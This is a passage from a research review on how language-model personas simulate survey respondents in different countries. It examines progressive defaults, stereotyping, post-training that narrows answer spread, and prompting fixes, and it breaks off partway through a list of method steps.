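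Personas with individual traits show a similar pattern. Qu and Wang (2024), in *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, gave ChatGPT the traits of WVS respondents. Its answers were most accurate for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, especially the United States. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) varied the prompt's language rather than the persona, and the model's moral judgments again matched survey answers best in WEIRD countries.

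### Seventy thousand personas and six economic preferences

A much larger audit used the Global Preference Survey, which measures how patient, trusting and generous people are, and how willing they are to take risks, return favors and punish unfair treatment. The audit used roughly 70,000 personas, each with the age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills of a real respondent in one of 74 countries. It tested eight setups of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and all but one used the local language of the survey.

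Within each country, the researchers checked whether people with higher scores had personas with higher scores:

| Preference | Countries with a positive correlation, average of all setups | Countries with a positive correlation, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | 98.7% | 100% |
| Patience | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Altruism | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Punishing unfairness | 85.3% | 86.5% |
| Returning favors | 83.3% | 89.2% |
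| Trust | 50.7% | 21.6% |

A positive correlation can still be tiny. The overall fit with individuals was modest, and the fit between country averages was worse. On trust, GPT-4o's correlation was positive in only 16 of the 74 countries, so in most of them it tended to predict more trust for people who were actually less trusting.

The better prompt language depended on the question. GPT-4o-mini's correlation for trust was positive in 62 countries with local-language prompts, but in only 27 with English prompts. For punishing unfairness, English prompts did slightly better, with a positive correlation in 73 countries compared with 65 for local languages.

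The audit probably overstates how well the models do in the countries where they have the least data. It left out Morocco and Cambodia because of translation problems and unusable answers, and it included only the most common interview language in each remaining country. Partly because of this language restriction, it covered 288 of Rwanda's 1,000 respondents and 316 of South Africa's 1,000, but 1,068 of the 1,072 Americans.

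### Evidence that does not fit the pattern

Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict how people in 125 countries would estimate the share of their fellow citizens who would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. People everywhere tend to underestimate this share. All four models made larger errors for poorer countries and those with less internet access, but income per person explained only 11% to 27% of the variation in the errors.

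The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by about 5 percentage points, roughly the same as a statistical regression. Its estimates of the gap between people's real willingness to give and their guesses about others correlated at 0.77 with the true gaps. This correlation is less impressive because the prompt included the real willingness, one of the two numbers used to calculate the gap. When Claude received only the country's name, its average error was 7.6 points. The estimates were also for whole countries, which are easier to simulate than individuals.

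On some questions, GPT-4's personas were less accurate for WEIRD countries. Lee and colleagues' personas matched people's reports of civic engagement less well in the United States and the United Kingdom than in Hong Kong and South Africa. But if most personas from every country say they don't give to charity, they will look most accurate where few people give. If 10% of personas in every country report a donation, they will be off by 20 percentage points in a country where 30% of people donate and by 50 points in one where 60% do. The smaller error would be due to the first country's lower donation rate, not to a better model of its people.

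Another project used language models to create "synthetic cultural agents" for small-scale societies and had them play the dictator game and the ultimatum game. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse, and then neither gets anything. The agents' behavior varied widely between cultures and qualitatively resembled that of real people in the societies where data existed. This is encouraging for piloting an experiment, but it gives little information about the size of the errors. The models may also have learned published results of such games in training, which would not help them with a society that nobody has studied.

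Very high accuracy can be misleading as well. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, built personas from 1,482 Chileans in a nationally representative survey. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all matched 94.0% of the answers about trust in political parties. The three models also had an identical precision of 0.883. (Precision is the share of a model's uses of an answer that are correct, averaged here over the answers by how often people gave them.)

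A model would get these scores by giving every persona the same answer. If 94% of people choose an answer and the model always gives it, its accuracy is 0.94 and its average precision is 0.94 × 0.94, or 0.88. So the models reproduced Chileans' general distrust of their parties, but these scores are not evidence that they could tell one Chilean from another. On the state of the national economy, where opinions differed more, 13 models matched only 44% to 55% of answers.

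### Two explanations for the direction

Personas could be less accurate outside WEIRD societies for two reasons, which would produce errors in different directions. The model's progressive default may carry over into the persona, so that a Jordanian persona answers partly as the model would without a persona. Or the country's name may prompt the model to use an exaggerated stereotype of its people, which for many non-Western countries would be conservative.

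We can write both in one formula. On a scale where higher numbers are more progressive, let D be the model's default answer, S its idea of the average person in a country, and H the real average. If the persona's answer P is a mixture in which the default has weight w, then

P = wD + (1 − w)S,

and the signed bias is

P − H = w(D − H) + (1 − w)(S − H).

If the model's idea of the country is accurate (S = H), only the default causes bias. If the default has no influence (w = 0), only the stereotype causes bias.

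Suppose a persona's answer on a ten-point scale, where higher is more progressive, is a weighted average of the model's default and its estimate of the country's average. The default is 8 and has a weight of 0.2. If the estimates are accurate, the persona is 0.2 points too progressive in a country that averages 7, and a full point too progressive in one that averages 3. The default on its own would therefore produce the largest progressive lean in the most traditional societies. But if the model estimates the second country's average as 1.75, the persona's answer is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 3.0, which matches the true average because the two errors cancel.

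| What to look at | If the default shows through | If the country's name calls up a stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Personas from traditional societies | Too progressive | Often too conservative |
| Differences between countries | Too small | Too large |
| Effect of naming the country | Moves the answers toward the people's, but not far enough | Can move the answers past the people's |

Both mechanisms make personas less accurate for people who differ most from the model's default or about whom it has the least information. Lower accuracy alone therefore can't show which mechanism is responsible.

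### Placing countries on a map of values

The clearest support for the default comes from the Inglehart–Welzel map, which summarizes World Values Survey answers on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival and security to self-expression. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, had Google's Gemma 4 31B answer the questions behind the map. When asked to answer as a "typical human", the model landed among the countries of Catholic Europe. When the prompt named a country, the answers moved toward that country's position but consistently fell short of it.

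The default account predicts this result, but the choice of countries makes it less decisive. Most of the ten countries in the study's main tests, such as Jordan, Ghana, Japan and Sweden, lie at the edges of the map, where an error in almost any direction places a country's personas nearer the middle. Countries between Catholic Europe and the edges would be a better test, because a persona there could more easily overshoot.

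When a persona doesn't shift far enough from the model's default toward a country's actual values, the direction of the error depends on the country. Swedes are more secular and value self-expression more than people in most of Catholic Europe. If the default is close to Catholic European values, a Swedish persona that falls short will be too traditional and a Jordanian one too liberal.

But naming the country doesn't always help. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an evaluation in which such prompts reduced bias for about 71% to 81% of 107 countries, leaving at least 20 where they did not. The model probably represents the people of those remaining countries inaccurately, because naming the country should have improved the answers everywhere if the model's default were the only problem.

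### Moral values in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) seems to favor the stereotype account. It asked several versions of GPT, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire, rather than to play individual personas. The questionnaire measures six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. More than 90,000 people in the same countries had answered it.

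The models overestimated the overall moral concern of some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated that of Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says the models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". Dolan reports in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (2026) that the errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The errors persisted when the researchers used local languages for nine non-English-speaking countries, and a different questionnaire covering 63 countries produced the same pattern.

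The change of sign between Western and non-Western countries doesn't prove that stereotypes caused it. Suppose Americans score 3.2 for moral concern and Nigerians 4.2, and a model predicts 3.7 for everyone. It will overestimate Americans and underestimate Nigerians even though it treats them identically. A stereotype in the usual sense would require the model to rank Americans above Nigerians, or to misjudge the difference in some other consistent way. Another test of several models on the same six values found that they understated moral diversity, which fits using one default for everyone better than exaggerating differences.

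The separate values are more informative. In American research, liberals tend to put more weight on care and equality, and conservatives more on loyalty, authority and purity. If we read the errors described by Dolan in that way, they point in both political directions:

| Value | Error in the models' estimates | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Too high in Western countries | More progressive than people |
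| Authority | Too high in Western countries | More conservative than people |
| Equality | Too low in most countries, especially less Western ones | More conservative than people |
| Purity | Too low in most countries, especially less Western ones | More progressive than people |

A progressive default would explain why the models underestimate purity in less Western countries, but not why they also underestimate equality there. The equality error looks more like a stereotype of hierarchical societies. Neither explanation fits the error on authority in the West well. These political labels come from the United States and may not apply everywhere, so the table is only a rough guide.

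The human data also allow other explanations. People in some cultures more readily choose the high end of a rating scale, whatever the question. A model that did not reproduce this habit would underestimate every value in those countries, even if it accurately represented what people care about. The main sample also came from the internet, so it may not have been representative, although the researchers adjusted the data for age and sex.

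### The Gulf states and Singapore

In *Beyond WEIRD*, the progressive lean was smaller in the Gulf than in the United States, and in the Gulf it reversed on sustainability. The default account on its own predicts a larger lean in the Gulf.

A stereotype explains the reversal but not why the Gulf bias was closest to the American one on women's employment, even though Western stereotypes about the region are common on that subject. The two mechanisms may have partly canceled there, if GPT-4 combined a strong default in favor of women working with an equally strong stereotype that Saudis oppose it. This is only a guess, and to test it, researchers would have to ask GPT-4 the same questions without a persona, to measure D, and then ask it to estimate the average Saudi answer, to measure S roughly.

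Results from Singapore show the default more clearly. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* gave GPT-5.4 personas 14 traits each, based on 2,012 Singaporeans in the WVS. They rated how justifiable various acts are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always):

| Act | People | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 |
| Abortion | 3.22 | 3.80 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 |
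| Parents beating children | 3.33 | 2.94 |
| Suicide | 2.42 | 1.77 |
| Claiming benefits without entitlement | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| A man beating his wife | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The personas were more liberal than Singaporeans about sex and family life but stricter about dishonesty and violence. A progressive default could explain the answers on divorce and homosexuality, while the answers on fraud look more like the result of social desirability bias. On the death penalty, the personas erred in the conservative direction, approving of it more than Singaporeans do. GPT-4 may have inferred this approval from Singapore's reputation for executing people.

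The personas were also much more favorable toward immigration. The largest error was on whether immigration to Singapore gives asylum to political refugees, where people averaged 0.52 and personas 1.76 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). This is partly a question of fact, and Singapore does not normally accept refugees. GPT-5.4 seems to have answered about immigration in general instead of immigration to Singapore.

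The size of the lean depended on the prompt format. When the researchers put all the questions in a single prompt, the personas' average for homosexuality fell from 5.05 to 4.20, which halved the error, but their average for divorce rose slightly. The study had no American personas for comparison, so it can't show whether the lean is larger in Singapore than in the United States.

### Differences within a country

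Personas can match a country's average and still misrepresent some of its people. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (Tan, Liu et al., 2026) divided the same 2,012 Singaporean WVS respondents into 98 groups by sex, age, ethnicity, religion or a pair of these, and found each group's most common answer to 214 questions. Asked whether taxing the rich to help the poor is essential to democracy, people over 65 most often chose 10 out of 10, but those aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5. Groups disagreed most about religion and least about social trust and membership in organizations.

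GPT-4.1 correctly predicted a group's most common answer only 57.4% of the time. This is a lenient test because it ignores how the rest of the group answered. On 49 of the questions, all the groups had the same most common answer, so the model could be right without distinguishing between them.

The models did better for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas. They did much worse for Malays aged 35 to 44, as *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* notes in its review of the study. Group size doesn't fully explain these differences. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, but Christians are a minority, and their religion is common in Western text. A WEIRD bias can therefore exist within a single Asian city.

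In Chile, the differences between groups were much smaller. González-Bustamante and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini personas with people on 16 questions and found no significant difference in accuracy between men and women or between urban and rural residents. Accuracy was highest for people aged 45 to 59, about 3 percentage points above that for people under 30. But the study did not compare levels of education or social class. Several of the questions also concerned trust in institutions that nearly everyone distrusts, so a model could give the same answer for everyone and still appear equally accurate for all groups.

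Class made a large difference in China. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, sampled 2,000 people from an online survey and built personas from their gender, age, education and income. One question asked whether a rich person deserves better medical services, with four possible answers:

| Model | Accuracy, low income | Accuracy, high income |
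|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.4% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.9% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 11.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 55.5% | 41.8% |

Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Three of the models did much worse than that for people with low incomes, so they must have been consistently wrong about them, as one would expect from a stereotype. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did no better than GPT-4o for the rich and hardly better for the poor.

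Qwen2.5, also Chinese, seems to be the exception, but it gave the same answer for 99.9% of the low-income personas. It chose a more common answer than the other models did, without representing the disagreement among poor people. Of the people surveyed, 83% had a college degree, so the poor people in the sample may differ from poor people in China generally.

Similar failures occur within the United States, the country that language models usually represent best. When the same researchers asked about abortion, in a question with three possible answers, GPT-4o matched 60% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats, whom it made too conservative. Random guessing would match about a third, so GPT-4o did worse than chance for Democrats, the largest party group in the sample.

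## What causes the skew?

Personas can give the wrong average answer, vary too little in their answers, or both, and these errors can have different causes. Researchers mainly blame training text that covers some populations better than others, post-training that favors certain kinds of answers, and persona descriptions with too little detail. The evidence about causes is better for the low variation than for the wrong average, because one study measured variation at each stage of a model's training.

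### Where in training the spread disappears

Ziaei tracked Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, through post-training. The institute released a version after each of three stages: instruction tuning on examples of good replies, then preference training on pairs of replies with one labeled as better, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Ziaei made the survey-tuned Tulu, whose answers rejected wife-beating for every respondent, by fine-tuning the preference-trained version on 15 WVS questions.

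All versions answered the same 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. The six questions, none used in fine-tuning, covered the importance of family, women as political leaders, confidence in religious institutions and the government, homosexuality, and wife-beating. Ziaei counted Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States as WEIRD, and Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria as non-WEIRD.

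| Training stage | Accuracy | Dispersion retention, WEIRD | Dispersion retention, non-WEIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey fine-tuning (from the preference-trained version) | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning removed about half of the overall spread, barely improved accuracy, and opened the gap between the two groups of countries. Preference training then restored a little of the spread in both groups. The timing of the gap is evidence against the usual explanation that human feedback causes the skew, because developers normally train on people's preferences after instruction tuning. Human feedback could still have contributed indirectly if some of the example replies used in instruction tuning came from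 older models trained on human feedback.

Random answers also create spread, so the equal figures before post-training don't prove that the original model represented Nigerians as accurately as Americans. A model that picked numbers at random on a ten-point scale would have a standard deviation of 2.87. For Nigerians' answers about wife-beating, that would give a dispersion retention of 1.44 (2.87/1.99), even though the model's answers contained no information about Nigeria. But the original model's spread wasn't all noise, since its answer distributions were closer to people's than those of any other model tested. Their average Wasserstein distance was 0.52, compared with 0.71 after instruction tuning.

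Survey fine-tuning improved accuracy but widened the gap further. In Nigeria, the fine-tuned model's answers had only 11% of the human spread. But in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), training on survey answers raised the average variance of a model's answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human value of 0.10.

For every post-trained model outside the Qwen family, Ziaei found similar mean absolute errors in WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries, but dispersion retention differed by 0.20 to 0.43, a gap that average error alone would not have revealed. The survey-tuned Tulu was slightly more accurate in non-WEIRD countries (59.5% compared with 55.8%), probably because some questions divide people less there, so a model that repeats the most common answer is right more often.

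The Qwen models are an exception. Qwen 3.5 9B had a WEIRD gap of at most 0.08, both before and after survey fine-tuning. Some of the original model's spread was probably noise, since the model matched only 9.9% of answers about homosexuality on a ten-point scale, about the same as random guessing. But one fine-tuned version reached 52.9% accuracy overall and kept 0.68 of the spread in both groups of countries. Post-training therefore doesn't have to produce a WEIRD gap, and the size of the gap seems to depend on the original model too.

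### Raising the temperature and mixing models

If a model still assigned reasonable probabilities to less common answers, sampling from those probabilities would restore the spread. Ziaei had used a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. Raising it to 1, at which a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, changed only 3.7% of the survey-tuned Tulu's answers, which implies that its most probable answer had an average probability of about 96%. Dispersion retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51 overall, and from 0.33 to 0.34 in the non-WEIRD countries. The same increase in temperature changed 7.1% of a fine-tuned Qwen model's answers but brought them no closer to the human distributions.

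Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1. Higher temperatures would produce more variety by making improbable answers more likely for every persona, whether or not real people give those answers.

Ziaei also tried sending a random 5% of the questions to the original Qwen model and the rest to the survey-tuned Tulu. On data not used to choose this share, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria and from 0.18 to 0.26 for Ethiopia.

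Ziaei takes the remaining gap as a sign that the models represent some populations poorly at a deeper level. The test can't establish this, because the size of the gap depends on how many questions go to the second model, Qwen. In a smaller tuning set, sending half the questions to Qwen raised overall retention to 0.98. But accuracy fell by more than 10 points and the distributions moved further from the human ones, so much of the added spread didn't match the spread in human answers.

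### Descriptions that say too little

Even a model with perfect knowledge of a country would lose spread if it gave one best guess for each short description. Let Y be a person's answer, X the description, and m(X) the average answer of everyone who fits it. For a given description, the expected squared error of a guess g is

E[(Y − g)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (m(X) − g)²,

which is smallest when g = m(X). We can split a person's distance from the population average into two parts:

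Y − E[Y] = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − E[Y]).

The first part averages zero among people with the same description. If we square both sides and average over the population, the product of the two parts therefore disappears:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(m(X)).

The best guesses vary less than people's real answers unless everyone with the same description gives the same answer. Suppose half of a population are farmers, who answer 2 or 6 equally often, and half are office workers, who answer 4 or 8 equally often. The best guesses are the group averages, 4 and 6, which have a variance of 1. The real answers have a variance of 5, so dispersion retention is √(1/5), or about 0.45.

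The best guesses average 5, the same as the population, and this holds in general because E[m(X)] = E[Y]. Short descriptions can therefore explain why accurate best guesses have too little spread, but not why their average would be too progressive. For the average to be too progressive, the model has to be wrong about how some group of people answers, or give something other than m(X).

Ziaei's ideal predictor makes these best guesses. The table compares its dispersion retention in seven of the countries with that of the survey-tuned Tulu:

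| Country | Best guesses | Survey-tuned Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Germany | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Brazil | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Indonesia | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Kenya | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Ethiopia | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The descriptions predict Nigerians' answers about as well as Germans', so they can't explain why the model reproduced over six times as much of the spread in Germans' answers as in Nigerians'. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the model's answers also varied less than the best guesses from the descriptions would, so it missed differences between people that could be predicted from their descriptions.

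A model that perfectly minimized the standard training loss would learn the whole distribution of answers for each description, and sampling from it would preserve their spread. Ziaei's argument that this loss pushes a model toward the average answer for each description therefore isn't quite right. It applies only if the model gives everyone with the same description the average answer.

At a temperature of 0, the model gives the most probable answer instead of the average, which can either remove or exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose people answer either 1 or 4. If 55% of one group and 95% of another answer 1, the group averages are 2.35 and 1.15, but the most common answer in both is 1, so the difference disappears. If 55% of one group and 45% of the other answer 1, the averages are almost equal (2.35 and 2.65), but the most common answers are 1 and 4, so the difference is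 exaggerated.

Choosing the most common answer could therefore explain some of the low figures in Africa and some of the high ones in the West. It can also shift the average. In the group where 55% answer 1, the real average is 2.35, but every persona answers 1. Even if the model's estimate of how the group is divided is exactly right, the personas will look too progressive if 1 is the progressive answer and too conservative if it is the conservative one.

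### How post-training narrows the answers

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models before and after post-training on how well they predicted the distribution of people's answers. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the model did no better than giving every answer the same probability. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement increased, and on the most divisive questions the post-trained models did worse than the originals.

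Hu and colleagues also split the average effect of post-training into two parts. Post-training improved scores by 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and lowered them by 1.74 points by making the predicted distributions too narrow.

They attribute the narrowing to a difference in what the two kinds of training reward. Suppose 70% of people answer yes and 30% answer no. In pre-training, the model's penalty for each answer it sees is −ln(q), where q is the probability it gave that answer. If it matches the 70–30 split, its average penalty is 0.61. If it gives "yes" a probability of 99%, the average rises to 1.39, because the penalty for each "no" is very large. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for producing high-scoring answers, so the model can do best by always producing the same one.

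One of Ziaei's experiments demonstrates this. It rewarded Qwen for each answer in proportion to the answer's popularity among people in the same country, with the most popular answer earning 1. In the 70–30 example, a model that matched the population would earn an average of 0.83 (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.3/0.7), while one that always said yes would earn 1. The training raised Qwen's accuracy from 38.4% to 47.5% but cut its dispersion retention from 0.73 to 0.21.

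However, this can't explain why Tulu lost most of its spread during instruction tuning, which normally uses the same kind of penalty as pre-training. The example replies may explain it better. If most requests in the training data come with one confident, polished reply, a model that copies them well will give confident, uniform answers. A model may also vary its answers less for countries it knows poorly, because it has learned less about how a person's traits affect their views there. That would explain why the gap opened at this stage, but Ziaei did not measure how much of the training text came from each country.

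In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested how the narrowing affects personas. They gave 59 questions about the economy to three pairs of open models. Each pair had a base version, with only pre-training, and a post-trained version. The models answered in their own words as members of six American groups, such as Republicans or Protestants, and another model matched each reply to one of the survey's answer options. In every comparison, the base versions' answers were distributed more like the human ones. The post-trained versions' replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base versions' replies, even at a temperature of 1.5.

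The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups, whereas the original models shrank them to about 70% of their real size. Post-training can thus make members of a group too alike and the groups too different, as stereotyping would. This might also help explain why Tulu's American personas varied more than their descriptions justified.

Nevertheless, when asked directly for a group's answer distribution, the post-trained version estimated it better in two of the three pairs and about equally well in the third. The narrowing therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost information about how people disagree. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays a helpful assistant who in turn plays the survey respondent, so every persona keeps some of the assistant's character. They note that post-training might instead just make outputs less varied,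 and their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

### Training text and the average answer

A model could lean progressive because its training text does. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the English training data of three open models and classified the documents using other language models. The pre-training data had 1.66 to 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The instruction data for one of the models, OLMo 3, had more than six, although less than 3% of its documents leaned either way.

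The models' positions on eight issues, such as welfare and migration, correlated with the positions in the training data at 0.88 on average. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already above 0.9 after pre-training and rose to 0.96 after instruction tuning, which suggests that much of the political lean came from the pre-training text.

The correlation is limited evidence that the training text caused the lean. The pre-training datasets were so similar in their positions (with an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own. Only an experiment that changed the training text could show causation. Santurkar and colleagues found that older models with only pre-training gave answers closest to those of moderate or conservative people, so pre-training doesn't always produce a liberal default.

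Training text might also explain why models' answers resemble those of people in WEIRD countries. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, put WVS questions to five models without personas and ranked countries by how closely each model's answers matched those of their people. They compared this ranking with one for each part of the WEIRD label. The rank correlation for "Western" was 0.25 for GPT-4 and 0.11 for BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. They attribute the difference to BLOOM's more diverse training text, but BLOOM differs from GPT-4 in many other ways, including its post-training.

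*Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025) describes research by Boelaert and colleagues in which models' answers varied too little, and the groups they resembled changed unpredictably from topic to topic. If overrepresented groups simply dominated the training text, models should favor the same groups on every topic. Unequal training text could still contribute to the errors, but it doesn't predict their direction on a given question.

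### Example replies, raters and rules

Post-training can also shift a model's average answer, and here too the example replies seem to matter more than the later preference training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) trained four small models on one of two popular instruction datasets and tracked their answers to 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. WildChat contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral. Alpaca contains model-written tasks, and 67% of its relevant examples supported the position in question.

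WildChat and Alpaca were not designed to teach political views, but models trained on them adopted these tendencies quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability that one Llama model would give a neutral answer by 0.38, and nearly all of that increase came in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead made it more supportive of immigration, by 0.15.

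Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed the models' positions much less, because the preferred and rejected replies mostly differed in style, tone or length, and rarely in values. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although support on climate change rose by 0.20 and 0.27 with two of the three training methods. When they created pairs of replies that took opposite sides, one method increased a model's support for immigration by 0.53. Raters' values can therefore change a model's positions substantially, but only if the replies they choose between express different values. Older feedback can also affect a model through example replies, since WildChat includes replies from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with human feedback.

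A model can amplify a small imbalance in its training examples. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on American survey questions where two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100%. On reworded versions of the training questions, every model favored whichever group had more examples, and by more than that group's share. A weaker shift in the same direction appeared on questions outside the training data.

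The lean was also hard to remove with preference training. When Liu and colleagues trained an already partisan model on balanced preference pairs, it stayed close to its original position. A second round of instruction tuning on balanced examples did remove the lean. If GPT-4's training worked similarly, balanced raters at the end might not have corrected a lean the model had acquired from earlier examples.

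Developers' rules for acceptable behavior could also skew answers by discouraging those that sound immoral or false. When the best models tested by Hu and colleagues predicted answers about conspiracy theories or manipulating other people, they were often less accurate than a guess that gave every answer equal probability. Safety training might have caused this by making such answers less likely, but the cause might also be that people rarely admit to these views in the training text. GPT-4.1 did unusually well on a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so post-training doesn't prevent every model from predicting unpopular attitudes.

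### What outsiders can't check about GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on public and licensed data and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. It omits the details of the datasets and the training method. Outside researchers therefore can't count the left-leaning documents in GPT-4's training text, find out how many documents came from Saudi Arabia or Nigeria, or examine the views of the people who judged its replies and the instructions they received.

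Outside researchers can't repeat Ziaei's comparison of training stages on GPT-4 because OpenAI hasn't publicly released the model's intermediate versions. The finished models show a similar pattern. In a smaller sample of 2,130 respondent-question pairs, GPT-4o's dispersion retention was 0.77 in WEIRD countries and 0.49 elsewhere, close to the final Tulu model's 0.83 and 0.45. But the cause could be different in GPT-4o, which could, for example, have lost its spread during preference training.

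The progressive lean in GPT-4's average answers is even harder to explain, because the model's training text, example replies, raters and rules could all have contributed. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by giving the same personas to each saved version of the model. It evidently tested a version with only pre-training, because the technical report compares that version's exam results with the finished model's.

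## Can better prompts and personas correct it?

Researchers can reduce some of the errors without retraining the model by changing the question, the persona or the answer format. But a change that brings the average answer closer to that of real people may leave the answers varying too little. Restoring that variation may still leave the average too progressive or preserve a group stereotype. The methods that help most also require answers from real people.

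### Changing the language and naming the country

The simplest way to bring a persona's average answer closer to that of a country's people is to name the country in the prompt or write the prompt in the country's language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested both methods on ten models, using 63 survey items in 11 languages. Of these, 39 items came from the World Values Survey and 24 from Hofstede's Values Survey Module, a questionnaire common in management research.

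The researchers took the 23 WVS questions on which answers varied enough and correlated the models' averages for 11 countries with the human averages:

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as "a human" | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Local language, nationality named | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| English, nationality named | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Naming the nationality helped more than changing the language. The researchers suggest that models can access knowledge about cultural differences more easily in English.

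The models reproduced some countries' patterns of answers across the questions much better than others'. For English prompts that named the nationality, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.92 for the Netherlands and 0.87 for the United States, but only 0.32 for Turkey and 0.20 for India. The simulated Indian answers had a correlation of 0.72 with Americans' answers, so they resembled Americans' answers much more than Indians'.

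Large errors in the averages remained too. The table shows how justifiable people and models considered three things, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model figures are averages over all ten models and all three kinds of prompt:

| Country | Homosexuality: people | Homosexuality: models | Divorce: people | Divorce: models | Abortion: people | Abortion: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 9.03 | 9.98 | 8.19 | 6.93 | 7.64 | 6.59 |
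| United States | 6.50 | 9.93 | 6.60 | 7.03 | 5.07 | 5.76 |
| China | 2.32 | 8.39 | 3.75 | 6.92 | 2.44 | 5.80 |
| India | 2.74 | 8.17 | 3.10 | 5.86 | 2.78 | 5.41 |
| Turkey | 2.08 | 7.87 | 4.40 | 5.84 | 2.57 | 5.28 |

These figures include prompts that changed only the language, so they somewhat understate the benefit of naming the nationality. But some models never rated homosexuality below 5 with any prompt.

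The models also made countries too similar. They were far too liberal for Turkey but too conservative for the Netherlands on divorce and abortion, as we would expect if a model's default answer influences its answers for every country. On these questions, the progressive lean was larger outside WEIRD countries, the opposite of the result in *Beyond WEIRD*. Part of the difference comes from the scale, which ends at 10. Dutch people averaged 9.03 on homosexuality, so no model could exceed their average by more than 0.97. The researchers also chose ethical questions on which countries disagree strongly, and their prompts described a nationality rather than an individual.

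Naming a country in the prompt adds little variety to the answers a model gives for that country. When the researchers ran the same prompt up to 12 times, mostly at a temperature of 1, an average of 87% of the replies matched the most common one. Naming a country can also bring out stereotypes. Asked about an ideal job, Gemini's Dutch persona described leading bicycle tours past windmills and cheese factories, and Llama's Russian persona sometimes began its replies with "Comrade".

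### Personas built from measured values

A country's name leaves the model to guess what its people value. Abels and colleagues put people's measured values into the personas instead, which could correct both the average and some of the lost spread. Their method has five steps:

1. Take one person's answers to the ten WVS questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which together place the person on its two axes.
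2. Replace each answer with a sentence that a language model has written in advance for everyone who gave that answer. An invented example is "You think homosexuality is rarely justifiable, but this says little about your other political views." The ten sentences form the persona.
3. Repeat this for a sample of WVS respondents from the target country.
4. Give the model each persona with a new question, record the probability of every answer, and average the probabilities across the personas.
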